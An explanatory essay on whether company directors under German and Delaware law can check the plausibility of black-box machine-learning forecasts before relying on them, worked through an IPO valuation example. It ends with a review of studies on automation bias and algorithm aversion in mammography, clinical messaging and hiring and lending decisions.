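# Plausibility checks on black-box model decisions, and the substitutes proposed when a check is impossible

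## The duty to check advice before relying on it

A plausibility check is a review of expert advice by someone who is not an expert in the matter. The reviewer checks that the advice is complete, consistent and compatible with what he or she already knows, but does not redo the expert's work. In several areas of law, a person may rely on advice only after making such a check. Courts developed the requirement with human advisers in mind, chiefly lawyers and auditors. Companies now also take advice from machine-learning models, many of which are black-box models, whose users cannot tell which inputs drove a given output, or how. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can check the plausibility of such advice, and what should replace the check if nobody can. The debate has gone furthest in German company law, but data protection law, the EU's AI Act, banking regulation and medicine raise versions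 of the same problem.

A typical case, which Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, works through, is a board that is thinking of taking its company public. If the company starts the process and then abandons it because investors value the shares at less than management had hoped, its reputation suffers. The board therefore wants a forecast of the price. A standard method fits a straight line through data on comparable companies that already have a stock-market listing:

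price-to-book ratio = a + b × return on equity

An analyst estimates the line's coefficients, a and b, from the comparable listed companies' returns on equity and ratios of market value to book value, which are public. The analyst then enters the company's own return on equity, taken from its business plan, and reads off the ratio that investors are likely to pay. If the line gives a ratio of 1.8 and the company's book value is €500 million, the forecast valuation is €900 million. A director with no training in statistics can still challenge that figure, for example by objecting that the comparable companies are in a different business or that the plan is too optimistic about next year's profits.

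A machine-learning model produces the same kind of number without anyone specifying which inputs matter or what shape the relationship has. Some of the variables it uses will make sense to an analyst, such as the company's credit rating. Others may not, such as Langenbucher's examples of the chief executive's looks, the daily hours of sunshine and the number of coffee shops around the stock exchange. With a black-box model, the board does not learn which variables moved the forecast, and any of them may correlate with the outcome only by coincidence or lose its predictive power when circumstances change. Ignoring the model is also risky, because in many cases it will forecast better than the regression, and it may become standard in the market. The directors therefore have to decide whether to act on the model's recommendation, meaning its output in a single case that a person is to decide.

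### What German law expects of a board

A German stock corporation has a management board and a separate supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board's members. Section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to run the company on its own responsibility, and lawyers interpret this as a ban on delegating management decisions. The board may let employees, consultants or software collect the facts and prepare the options, and it may leave the execution to others, but it must make the decision itself. Langenbucher describes the underlying expectation as ownership. Directors must make a decision their own even when other people have done most of the work on it, and when they delegate, they must still organise and supervise. Whether a board that routinely follows a model still owns its decisions is disputed.

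Under Section 93, members of the management board must apply the care of a prudent and conscientious manager and must compensate the company for damage caused by a culpable breach. Gärtner (2012), in *BB-Rechtsprechungsreport zur Organhaftung 2010/2011*, a survey of German case law on directors' liability, explains that the board has no discretion under this standard where a statute or the company's own articles dictate the answer. Business decisions fall under the business judgment rule, so a board member does not breach the duty if he or she could reasonably assume that he or she was acting for the good of the company on the basis of appropriate information. Directors are therefore not liable merely because a flotation fails. In a criminal case of February 2022, published by the case reporter HRR-Strafrecht, the Federal Court of Justice repeated that business activity is unthinkable unless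 boards have wide discretion.

The German business judgment rule is less favourable to directors than its American model. A court in the United States presumes that directors acted with due care. In Germany, the company has to prove that it suffered damage and that the director's conduct caused it, and the director then has to prove that there was no culpable breach. German courts also expect directors to gather a lot of information before they decide, which scholars have criticised as a threat to the rule, as Langenbucher notes. A director who followed advice that turned out to be wrong therefore needs to be able to show why following it was reasonable.

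### The ISION judgment

In its ISION judgment of 20 September 2011 (II ZR 234/09), the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set out what such a director must show. The company wanted to buy another business and pay with its own shares, which it borrowed from its majority shareholder. It would then issue new shares to that shareholder, who would give up the claim to the return of the borrowed shares instead of paying cash.

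The plan was unlawful. The court held that a company's own shares are not a valid contribution in kind, so the shareholder still owed the issue price in cash. The company breached section 93 by handing over the new shares without receiving that payment. The shareholder later became insolvent and could not pay. When the company also became insolvent, its insolvency administrator sued two former members of the management board and one member of the supervisory board.

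The two managers replied that they were not lawyers and had relied on one. Their adviser was their co-defendant, a supervisory board member and partner in a law firm that regularly advised the company. He had suggested the strategy, and his firm had been hired to work on the capital increase. According to Gärtner, the managers obtained no other legal advice and followed his without asking any questions.

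The court rejected the defence. It agreed that the managers lacked the knowledge to judge the point themselves, but held that they therefore had to take proper advice, and that simply asking someone they believed to be competent was not enough. They also could not rely on the supervisory board, because its duty to monitor does not replace the management board's own duties. The lawyer was liable too, because he had specialist knowledge and should have recognised the legal position.

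The judgment sets four conditions for a board that lacks the necessary expertise. The board must give the adviser a full account of the company's circumstances and the necessary documents. The adviser must be independent and professionally qualified to answer the question. Finally, the board must carefully check the answer for plausibility. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2021) adds in its summary of the case that the opinion must be in writing.

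The most detailed commentary on these conditions is an editorial in a German commercial-law journal, Strohn (2012), *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?*, whose title asks whether specialist advice offers managers a way out of liability. Strohn says the written opinion should record what the adviser was told, because the manager will have to prove it in court. A manager who withholds a fact, wrongly thinking it irrelevant, keeps the defence only if that mistake was blameless, which it rarely will be. On competence, he observes that a lawyer who specialises in residential tenancies can hardly give an opinion on a difficult question of stock corporation law.

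The ISION managers had the most obvious trouble with the requirement that the adviser be independent. Strohn reasons from the purpose of the advice. Managers have a duty to examine other people's proposals, and one who cannot do so himself may appoint a qualified stand-in. The examination must still be separate from the drafting, because the person who drafted the proposal will naturally try to show that it is sound. Strohn thinks the company's own lawyers can count as independent unless management has already settled on the result and merely wants legal advice to justify it. A practitioners' overview on Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the Regional Court Munich I also regards in-house legal departments as generally suitable.

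The last condition is the plausibility check, which Strohn calls the most problematic of the four. Its purpose is easier to state than its content. Courts want to prevent managers from hiding behind a favourable opinion obtained only for cover. They could otherwise do so because the judgment does not hold managers liable for their adviser's mistakes. Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, a debtor is normally responsible for the fault of anyone it uses to perform its obligations, but the court declined to apply that rule to board members who consult a lawyer on the company's behalf. If taking expert advice were enough, a board could avoid liability by buying an opinion, and the company would have no claim against its managers however foolish the opinion was. The check requires what Strohn describes as the manager's own contribution, which provides a basis for holding the manager responsible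 for adopting the adviser's view.

Cahn (2016), in *Business Judgment Rule und Rechtsfragen*, accepts this result but not the court's reason for it. The court had argued that an outside adviser works within the company's sphere of duties rather than the directors'. Cahn answers that the two spheres largely coincide, because directors have a duty to keep the company out of legal trouble. He thinks the better explanation is that directors owe only careful conduct. They must inform themselves about matters beyond their expertise, but they need not have that expertise, and they do not guarantee their sources against defects that careful selection and examination could not have revealed. Otherwise nobody could estimate the risk of joining a board, given the range of subjects it deals with. Cahn's explanation makes the check even more important, because careful selection and examination are then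 all that directors owe.

### Delaware's lighter rule

Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal seat, takes a different approach. Section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on information, opinions or reports from the company's officers, employees or board committees. If the advice comes from an outside expert, the director must also reasonably believe that the matter lies within the expert's professional competence, and the corporation, or someone acting on its behalf, must have selected the expert with reasonable care. Langenbucher points out that courts review both requirements strictly and that the business judgment rule does not help directors with either.

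Section 141(e) concerns the director's honesty and the adviser's credentials, and contains no separate duty to test the advice. On the facts of ISION, an American court would probably have concentrated on whether the managers had good reason to choose this lawyer and to think him competent. Their failure to ask him anything would have counted, if at all, as evidence about their good faith, whereas in Germany it was a failing in its own right. With a black-box model, a duty to choose carefully is much easier to satisfy than a duty to check plausibility, because a board can investigate the model's track record and supplier without understanding any of its outputs.

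Neither rule fits a model exactly. Section 141(e) refers to officers, employees and "any other person", and a model is none of these. One could treat it as a technical tool, like a spreadsheet. The directors would then have to make sure that it meets the market standard and that staff use it properly, but they would not have to carry out a plausibility check in the ISION sense. One could also treat it as analogous to an expert. Langenbucher rejects both comparisons. She argues that the American and German rules on expert advice presuppose that directors can follow an expert's explanation or ask for a better one, which a black-box model does not allow.

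### Does ISION reach beyond legal advice?

ISION concerned a question of law, and it is not obvious that the same conditions apply to a business matter such as a price forecast for a flotation. Kunitz (2023), in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz?*, a guide for small and medium-sized firms, takes the view that the ISION principles apply to any business decision that rests on outside knowledge, and that they determine what counts as appropriate information under the business judgment rule. He draws on an article by the legal scholars Elena Dubovitskaya and Annika Buchholz.

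The case against applying ISION's conditions to business advice starts from the strictness of the judgment. On the prevailing view, the business judgment rule does not cover questions to which the law dictates the answer, and Cahn reads ISION as holding directors to a harsher standard for legal errors than for business ones. If that is right, conditions the court designed for the harsher standard do not automatically apply under the milder one. Cahn himself thinks one standard should apply to both. He argues that a director who knowingly breaks the law is liable under the ordinary test anyway, and that outsiders whom the law protects can still sue the company whether or not its directors have to reimburse it. His aim is to relax the treatment of legal errors. But if he is right, it also becomes harder to explain why a board should examine a lawyer's opinion and accept a consultant's without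 examining it.

The court's other decisions are mixed. Strohn discusses a 2007 case in which the managing director of a limited company asked an auditor whether the company was insolvent, since insolvency would have barred him from making further payments. The auditor wrongly said that it was not, the director kept making payments, and the court dismissed the claim against him. So the conditions already apply to advice from non-lawyers, and a director can meet them. However, the auditor's accounting answer mattered because a legal prohibition depended on it.

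In *II ZR 146/09* (2011), decided seven months before ISION, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) considered the liability of an auditing firm's board member who had expanded a branch based on an earnings forecast that proved wrong. The appeal court had found him liable for disregarding the forecasting techniques customary in the industry. The Federal Court of Justice set that ruling aside because judges must normally hear an expert on such a question unless they can show that they have the expertise themselves. Gärtner infers that a board which ignores customary techniques risks liability despite the business judgment rule. A layperson's plausibility check would not have settled the dispute, which was about how the defendant had made his forecast.

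According to Kunitz, the company lawyer Ulrich Noack also objected in 2019 that the ISION principles do not fit an artificial adviser, because its expertise had not yet been proven and because the court had made the rules for humans advising humans. Kunitz expects the point to remain open until the Federal Court of Justice rules on it. The disagreement matters somewhat less in practice than it might seem, since a director not bound by ISION must still show a reasonable belief that the information was appropriate, and that is hard to do for a forecast that nobody on the board had any reason to trust. How much the board must examine remains in dispute, as does whether it must examine the individual forecast or may examine the model.

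### Why a model is a black box

A board may be unable to see how a model reached its forecast because the supplier keeps the workings secret, because the directors lack the training to follow them, or because the model is too complex for anyone to follow. People use the phrase "black box" for all three cases, although their remedies have little in common.

A software company that sells a scoring formula with five inputs may cite trade secrecy and refuse to reveal their weights, even though a competent analyst could explain the formula in ten minutes if she were allowed to see it. Disclosure would remove this commercial obstacle. The purchase contract could require it, an auditor could inspect the formula under a promise of confidentiality, or a statute could compel the supplier to open its files. A board that signed the contract without asking for any of this has a weak case for claiming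 that a check was impossible.

The managers in ISION lacked the expertise to judge a point of stock corporation law, and the court told them to find someone who could judge it and then to think about the answer. The same remedy works for a model whose documentation is complete but which only experts can understand. The directors can learn some statistics or have a statistician explain the regression to them.

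Neither disclosure nor hiring an expert resolves technical complexity. According to Kunitz, the difficulty usually arises because a neural network passes its inputs through many layers, producing a chain of calculations that is almost impossible to retrace, even for the developers. Publishing the code and every numerical weight would satisfy a demand for disclosure but would not give the board a reason for the forecast. Hiring an expert helps less than it did in ISION, because the expert has the same difficulty retracing the calculations. The company can choose a simpler model that people can read, though it may be less accurate, or use research on explainable AI, which develops methods for making a complex model's outputs intelligible.

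These obstacles often occur together. A bank that licenses a neural network from an outside supplier may have to overcome the supplier's secrecy and its own staff's inexperience before it discovers that the network is still too complex to check. The distinction matters for liability because a careful board could have removed the first two obstacles. Only complexity leaves the board in a situation that the court's conditions did not cover, in which the advice comes without reasons and nobody else can supply them.

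## The steps of a plausibility check, applied to a black-box model

ISION required directors to check a lawyer's advice for plausibility but left open what they should look for. The Federal Court of Justice settled this in a judgment of 28 April 2015 (II ZR 63/14). It held that directors must examine whether the contents of the advice indicate that the adviser had all the necessary information and processed it, which is not the same as reviewing the advice legally. They must also check whether he answered, without contradicting himself, the questions that would occur to anyone without legal training, and whether the advice raises new ones.

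A layperson who has a written opinion can do all of this, and the director does not have to agree with the adviser. Langenbucher (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands*, an editorial in a German commercial-law journal, instead describes the check in ISION as a comparison between the expert's result and the directors' own market knowledge, experience and intuition. The 2015 list does not include such a comparison, although a director with no relevant experience would struggle to tell which questions are obvious.

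The board considering a share offering can ask the same questions about a forecast. The analyst's regression valued the company at €900 million, or 1.8 times its book value, and the directors think this is about right. Suppose the coefficients are a = 0.6 and b = 10, and the projected return on equity in the business plan is 12%. The company has also licensed a black-box model, which its supplier trained on a much larger dataset of past offerings. The model's output is €650 million, without reasons.

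### Did the adviser have the necessary information?

The directors can still ask this about a model, because answering doesn't require following the model's calculations. They can find out what data the supplier trained it on, which years and markets the data cover, and which figures about their own company the analyst entered.

The court expected directors to judge from the contents of the advice, but a bare figure of €650 million does not show how it was produced. The directors therefore have to look beyond the advice, to the model's documentation and a record of what the analyst entered.

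Langenbucher lists defects that a director might find this way. The data may predate a fundamental change, such as a financial crisis, a pandemic or a war. They may support good forecasts in general but not for the company's market niche. They may also be unreliable, for instance because they include unverified material from social media.

*KI in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands der Aktiengesellschaft* (Langenbucher 2023), a longer policy paper, gives the example of a bank that wants to forecast the effects of closing branches. If the bank trains a model on closures in a single German state, the model may fit those closures very well and still forecast badly elsewhere because it has adapted to their peculiarities, a problem statisticians call overfitting. The equivalent for a share offering would be a training set mostly of American software companies that went public when interest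 rates were close to zero. A director of a German machine-tool manufacturer can object to such a training set without knowing statistics.

The director will find it harder to tell whether her objection matters with a model than with a lawyer. A lawyer knows which facts matter to a legal question, so lawyer and client can agree on which information is necessary. Nobody chooses the necessary information for the model. As Langenbucher explains in her 2024 essay, the method only assumes that the data are extensive enough to contain the important variables. The director may notice that the data leave out companies' order books, but other variables may carry the same information. A gap she would never think of could also ruin the forecast. Checking the information can therefore give the board good reasons to distrust a forecast, but finding nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the forecast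 is sound.

### Did the adviser process the information?

A director can compare what she told the adviser with what his written opinion covers. If she told him about a pending lawsuit and the opinion doesn't mention it, she knows to ask. The regression is just as easy to follow, because each percentage point of return on equity adds 0.1 to the ratio and €50 million to the valuation. If the company lowers its planned return from 12% to 8%, the forecast must fall by €200 million to €700 million, which a director can confirm with simple arithmetic.

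A black-box model fails this part of the check as the court framed it. The analyst may have entered every relevant figure, but an input can leave the output unchanged, and the board does not see how much weight each one has. The closest replacement is an experiment in which the analyst changes the planned return on equity and runs the model again, or compares versions of the model with and without a given variable. Langenbucher considers comparing versions workable for models that use relatively little data. With very large data sets and neural networks, she writes, it is no longer easy to identify individual variables without losing some precision.

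The result of such an experiment can also be hard to interpret. Suppose the lower return on equity moves the model's forecast from €650 million to €640 million. The directors learn that the forecast barely depends on their profit plan, at least for a company like theirs, but not whether that is a mistake. Investors may discount every issuer's profit plan, in which case it should have little effect on the forecast. Or the forecast may depend on the credit rating, which reflects much of the same information and which the analyst left unchanged. The directors knew in advance what answer the regression had to give, but here they have nothing to compare the result with. Langenbucher makes a similar point about a director who can test how the output responds to changes but still does not understand the broader picture.

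An experiment can even reinforce an error. Langenbucher notes that a forecast may be wrong even though the relevant information was available, for example because the model's correlations run opposite to cause and effect. Companies that hire a prestigious bank to manage their offering may achieve high valuations because such banks pick strong companies. If the analyst enters a more prestigious bank in the model and the forecast rises by €40 million, the directors may conclude that the bank is worth its higher fee and pay for an effect that does not exist.

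### Did the adviser answer the obvious questions?

The obvious question about the €650 million figure is why investors would pay €250 million less than the figures for comparable companies suggest. A human analyst might answer that investors dislike the company's dependence on one customer. If a director then pointed out that the company signed two more large customers last month, the analyst would either revise the figure or explain why the new contracts make little difference.

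Langenbucher acknowledges that nothing like this happens with a black-box model. She argues that human experts tend to start from an understanding of the world, form a hypothesis and perhaps collect data to test it. A machine-learning model comes from a search for predictors that involves no theory, so nobody can ask about the theory behind it. Even if the directors learned that the chief executive's looks were driving the forecast, they would still want to know why investors care about looks.

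A board could question the forecasting model through a language model, but the answers need not describe how the forecasting model arrived at €650 million, because the language model would compose them afterwards. They would be fluent and possibly free of contradictions, so this part of the check would be complete on paper. Langenbucher warns that there is no conversation with an AI, even if large language models make it seem so, and her policy paper adds that they can give wrong information in a tone of complete conviction. Research on explainable models tries to provide explanations that reflect how a model reached its output.

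The directors can do more to check for contradictions. According to Langenbucher, a board cannot defend itself by citing the result of an arbitrary AI query unless the forecast is clearly repeatable in the same or a similar form. Directors can insist on this without technical knowledge. They can have the analyst rerun the forecast with slightly rounded figures, and ask the supplier to retrain the model on a different sample of past offerings. If the results range from €500 million to €1.1 billion, the board should give the original €650 million little weight. If they stay close together, the forecast is at least not an accident, although a model with unsuitable training data can produce the same wrong figure every time.

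Repeating the forecast also makes it harder for a board to keep querying until it gets the number it wants. Langenbucher considers choosing a convenient model, trimming the data or adjusting the query just as impermissible as shopping for a favourable legal opinion.

### Does the advice raise new questions?

A director can notice an odd forecast without understanding the model, such as a valuation far below the regression's or a forecast that rises when planned profits fall. Getting her questions answered may be much harder. Langenbucher describes a board member who has a gut feeling that the data are biased or do not reflect her company's situation. She could ask a human expert whether correcting for this would change the result, but with a black-box model she may be unable to find out.

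The supplier can still tell her about the model's training data and past errors, and a statistician can tell her whether the company resembles those in the data, but neither can tell her why this company's forecast is €650 million. The 2015 judgment describes a check in which open questions go back to the adviser, who settles them or loses the client's confidence, but it does not say what directors should do when they have asked everyone and the central question is still open.

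### Does the result fit the directors' experience?

The comparison with experience needs only the model's output and the directors' own knowledge, so it also works for a black box. If the analyst misplaces a decimal point and the forecast comes out at €6.5 billion, the board will notice immediately.

The comparison is much less useful when the forecast looks right. If the output had been €880 million, the directors would probably have accepted it, even if it depended mainly on the hours of sunshine. If a lawyer reached a sensible conclusion for absurd reasons, the directors could see that in his written opinion, but they can't see which variables a black-box model relied on. Agreement is also poor evidence if the directors and the training data share a bias. For example, a board that formed its expectations during a boom will find nothing strange in a forecast based on boom-time prices.

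### Whether directors may use a forecast they cannot verify

Legal scholars Elena Dubovitskaya and Annika Buchholz, whose work Kunitz drew on, took the strictest position in a 2023 article, *Die Geschäftsleitung und der Rat des Algorithmus*. According to Langenbucher, they argue that people cannot verify an AI forecast, least of all one from a black-box model, and that directors therefore may not use such a model.

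Langenbucher replies that the court in ISION never asked for verification in that sense. The directors consulted a lawyer because they lacked legal expertise, so the court cannot have expected them to assess the substance of his opinion. It expected them to read expert reports critically, as experienced managers, and thought the plan should have struck them as illegal. On this view, directors don't have to refute a model's calculations, but a director who senses that a forecast is wrong should follow up, above all by examining the data. Langenbucher concedes that the director cannot resolve her doubts by questioning the model and discussing the forecast with it, as she could with a person, so the method of the check has to change.

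The 2015 judgment supports Langenbucher on the main point, because the court expressly ruled out a legal review. But it also gives Dubovitskaya and Buchholz an argument, because whether the adviser processed the information and whether he answered the obvious questions are separate parts of the check. Both depend on his reasons, and a black-box model offers none. Langenbucher's version keeps the comparison with experience, but has directors ask about the data instead of questioning the adviser. Directors can do that, but it is less than the court requires of them when they consult a lawyer.

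Langenbucher's case is stronger where the forecast concerns something the directors know about. In ISION, they needed a lawyer because they lacked the expertise to judge whether a company's own shares are a valid contribution in kind. But a director may know a good deal about what investors pay for companies in her industry. A board that uses a model to forecast prices or demand is trying to improve a decision that belongs to its own job, and Langenbucher concludes that it must check plausibility all the more. The board should look for places where the known weaknesses of AI may have affected the forecast and apply human strengths there, but she does not expect it to retrace the data work or review the code.

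In her 2023 editorial, Langenbucher found plenty of room for a critical, experienced look at a model's output. She was more doubtful in her 2024 essay, where she rejects the comparison with a human expert and concludes that the law first needs a new account of how boards make decisions.

Langenbucher names several other German scholars who keep the plausibility check in different forms: Florian Möslein, Ulrich Noack, Dirk Zetzsche, and Gerald Spindler with his co-author Seidel. Möslein wants directors to acquire technical understanding and remain in control of the process. Noack objected in 2019 that the ISION principles do not fit an artificial adviser, but in 2020 he proposed that directors test whether the result is logically consistent. Zetzsche, like Langenbucher, tells directors to look for known weaknesses.

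Zetzsche's test suits a black-box model better than Noack's. Noack's is much less effective here because the directors can compare outputs with one another but cannot see the steps behind them. With Zetzsche's, a director can discover that the training data end in 2021 without seeing the calculations. However, outdated data are a defect of the whole model. A director who finds no such defect has learned that the model is generally suitable, but still knows little about the forecast of €650 million.

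Even if Dubovitskaya and Buchholz are right that the full check is impossible, it does not automatically follow that boards are prohibited from using black-box models. In a 2012 commentary, Strohn called the check the most problematic of the ISION conditions, and Langenbucher reports that Strohn later took the view that boards may use AI that nobody can explain. Langenbucher herself proposes that courts examine a decision more closely the less it is a matter of business judgment and the more the board has left to the model.

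In one of her examples, a board learns of the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold and decides to invest in developing a drug. The directors do not need to know how AlphaFold works. They can treat a possible error as a known unknown, an uncertainty they have identified but cannot resolve, and compare its cost with the profit from a successful drug. At the other extreme, a bank hands most of its risk measurement to a model. Banking law requires the bank to measure its risks, so this is not a business judgment, and Langenbucher would have courts apply their closest scrutiny, the ISION check.

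The share offering falls between these examples. Going public is a business decision, but a valuation forecast does more than suggest an idea. If the company needs at least €800 million to make the offering worthwhile, a forecast of €650 million is practically enough to rule it out. The directors could treat the risk of error as a known unknown only if they knew roughly how often the model is wrong and by how much.

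Langenbucher accepts that some uses require an explanation. Legal rules may demand that someone can reproduce how a forecast came about, as in a bank's risk management. She would also not allow a bank's board to base lending decisions solely on a black-box model's proposals if the resulting loans indirectly discriminate against a protected group. She limits particular uses, whereas Dubovitskaya and Buchholz object to black-box models in general. Möslein and Holger Fleischer, another company-law scholar, expect that boards will increasingly have to consult AI before they decide, whether or not anyone can explain its forecasts. If the law required this but also banned black-box models in general, a board could breach its duty either by using such a model or by ignoring it.

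### Surprising but correct recommendations

The €650 million forecast may be right. A company pays for a forecasting model partly because the model will sometimes be right when the directors are wrong, and those forecasts will look implausible to them. Directors who accept only forecasts that fit what they already believe lose this benefit.

Suppose the board accepts any forecast within 10% of its own estimate of €900 million and otherwise keeps that estimate. The board will then always act on a valuation between €810 million and €990 million. The model can adjust the board's estimate by up to 10% but can never overturn it. If the model forecasts €650 million, the board will use €900 million, as it would have without the model.

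A human expert who surprises the board is less of a problem, because the directors can ask for reasons, and good reasons may change their minds. The conversation can expose the expert's mistakes or correct the directors' own. With a black-box model, the directors can only judge the output against their existing beliefs, which may themselves be wrong.

Knowing which variable caused the surprise does not always help. Langenbucher describes Kreditech, a German financial technology company that used AI to assess loan applicants. One of the most important predictors of default was whether an applicant's computer had a certain unusual font installed. A loan officer could reasonably have dismissed this as a coincidence, but the font turned out to come from an online casino, so the correlation probably reflected gambling. Ignoring the font would therefore have thrown away useful information. However,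 a typesetter might have the same font for professional reasons, and the model would wrongly count it against him. Avoiding both mistakes required finding out where the font came from, and in a fully black-box system nobody would have known that the font mattered.

In her policy paper, Langenbucher warns of the danger of relying on the reviewer's beliefs. Directors may overestimate their own knowledge of the market, and a director who sets intuition against the model's result has replaced cooperation with confrontation. Because people, including experts, judge probabilities badly, neither ritual questioning nor home-made intuition is necessarily a suitable safeguard. Insisting that a person make the final decision may achieve nothing or even lead to worse decisions. These warnings are difficult to reconcile with her editorial, which makes market knowledge, experience and intuition the standard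 of the check.

Her 2024 essay illustrates the conflict with an AI that recommends a candidate for a vacant board seat. The directors feel uneasy about the candidate but are convinced that the AI's judgment is better than theirs. Langenbucher asks whether they would own the decision if they followed the recommendation, and leaves the question open. If they appoint the candidate, their check has made no difference, but if they override the recommendation, they act on a judgment they consider inferior.

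The ban that Dubovitskaya and Buchholz favour would spare the directors this choice, but the board would then fall back on the regression's figure of €900 million, launch the offering, and perhaps have to abandon it publicly when investors offered €650 million. The ban's defenders could answer that directors can learn from a surprise only if they understand it, and that lawmakers may reasonably prefer a decision someone can justify to one that is slightly more likely to be right. That is persuasive if the black-box model is only a little more accurate than the alternatives. If it is much more accurate, shareholders could lose a lot because directors make worse decisions for reasons they can explain.

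Langenbucher's position needs a way to distinguish useful doubts from mere disbelief, and her policy paper contains the beginnings of one. She thinks human directors are strongest mainly when the data are a poor guide, such as during a war, a technical breakthrough or a change in customers' preferences. They may also see that a proposal would break the law or damage the company's reputation even though the forecast behind it is correct. A director's objection should therefore carry the most weight when it rests on a fact that the data cannot contain. If the company's largest competitor cancelled its own share offering yesterday, a model trained on last year's data cannot reflect this. If the director knows only facts that are in the model's data and simply thinks that growth matters more than debt, her objection should count for little against a model with a better record. To apply this test,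 directors must know what the data cover, but they don't need to see the model's calculations. The test does not help a director who has only a vague sense that something is wrong, as is often the case with intuition.

The board also does not have to choose between €900 million and €650 million. Statisticians combine two independent and unbiased estimates by weighting each one by the inverse of its squared typical error. If the directors are typically wrong by €100 million and the model by €50 million, the model's forecast gets four times the weight:

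(1 × 900 + 4 × 650) / 5 = 700

The combined estimate is €700 million, which is €50 million above the model's forecast and €200 million below the directors' own. A board that needs €800 million would not go ahead.

The company can also look for outside evidence by asking its banks to sound out a few large investors in confidence before it announces anything. If they would pay about €650 million, the directors have good reason to believe the forecast even though nobody has explained it. This costs far less than a failed offering, but many decisions can't be tested this way. For example, a bank has no similar way to find out whether a borrower will repay before it makes the loan.

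The weighting depends on typical errors, which the directors cannot learn from one forecast, however carefully they examine it. They need a record of how earlier forecasts turned out, including those that looked wrong at the time. Since most companies go public only once, the board would have to get that record from the supplier.

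## How well reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Directors reviewing a forecast can err by following a wrong recommendation or overriding a right one. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations they override, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones they override. A plausibility check makes decisions more accurate only if the hit rate is high enough to make up for the false alarms.

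Calculating either rate requires knowing the correct answers. Researchers therefore mostly choose cases whose outcomes they already know and show people recommendations about them, making sure that some are wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is reluctance to follow it even when it is right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes a strict measure from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. The measure counts only cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong output. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake without the machine still misses the error, but automation bias is not the cause.

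### Mammograms

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without help and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious regions. The researchers chose the cases so that the system was wrong in 28, missing 14 cancers and marking regions in 14 women without cancer.

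For cancers that the AI system missed, the median detection rate was 71% when readers worked without AI and 39% when the same readers used it. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these mammograms when the readers had the AI's help.

The system's false marks did not reduce readers' accuracy. Readers correctly cleared a median of 21% of these healthy women without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper, describes one normal mammogram on which the system displayed three marks. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region of it when working alone, but only two did with the system's help. The researchers advise manufacturers to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks themselves.

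A likely reason for the difference is that readers can examine a false mark, but a missed cancer has no mark to examine. Similarly, directors can question a €650 million valuation that looks too low, but a danger the model has missed does not appear in the forecast.

This was a pilot study with ten readers, all of whom worked without AI first, and the system was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. AI support can help when the mix of cases is more ordinary. In 2025, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reported a test on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the 12 radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy tissue more accurately overall with AI, although the researchers found no evidence of a change in average sensitivity (the share of cancers detected)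 or specificity (the share of healthy women cleared). The two results are compatible because a system that misleads readers badly when it is wrong can still help them on average if it is usually right.

An older experiment produced a similar result. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced scored 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped a good deal, but even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

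The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without the system. The radiologists might have made some of the errors anyway. The 2026 experiment allows that comparison, because each reader assessed every case twice.

### Other planted errors

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians also missed most of the planted errors, catching about a quarter to a third of them. They noticed omissions about as well as false statements.

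In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct rating (17%) as after seeing a planted error (21%). A company that records only whether its directors raised doubts about a recommendation will therefore not learn whether those doubts changed the final decision.

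The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

### Hiring and lending

Professionals mostly erred in the other direction in a large experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and in a game they received a loan and decided how much of it to pay back. The researchers then trained models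 to predict from personal details who would do well.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two of these applicants. Their pay depended on the past performance of one applicant they chose. About a third decided alone, and the others saw grades from one of two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models used neither. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

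Participants followed the discriminatory models as often as the fair ones, so the warning made no measurable difference. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed 55% of the advice, when tossing a coin between two applicants would have matched it 50% of the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but they earned no more than those who had no model. The researchers conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

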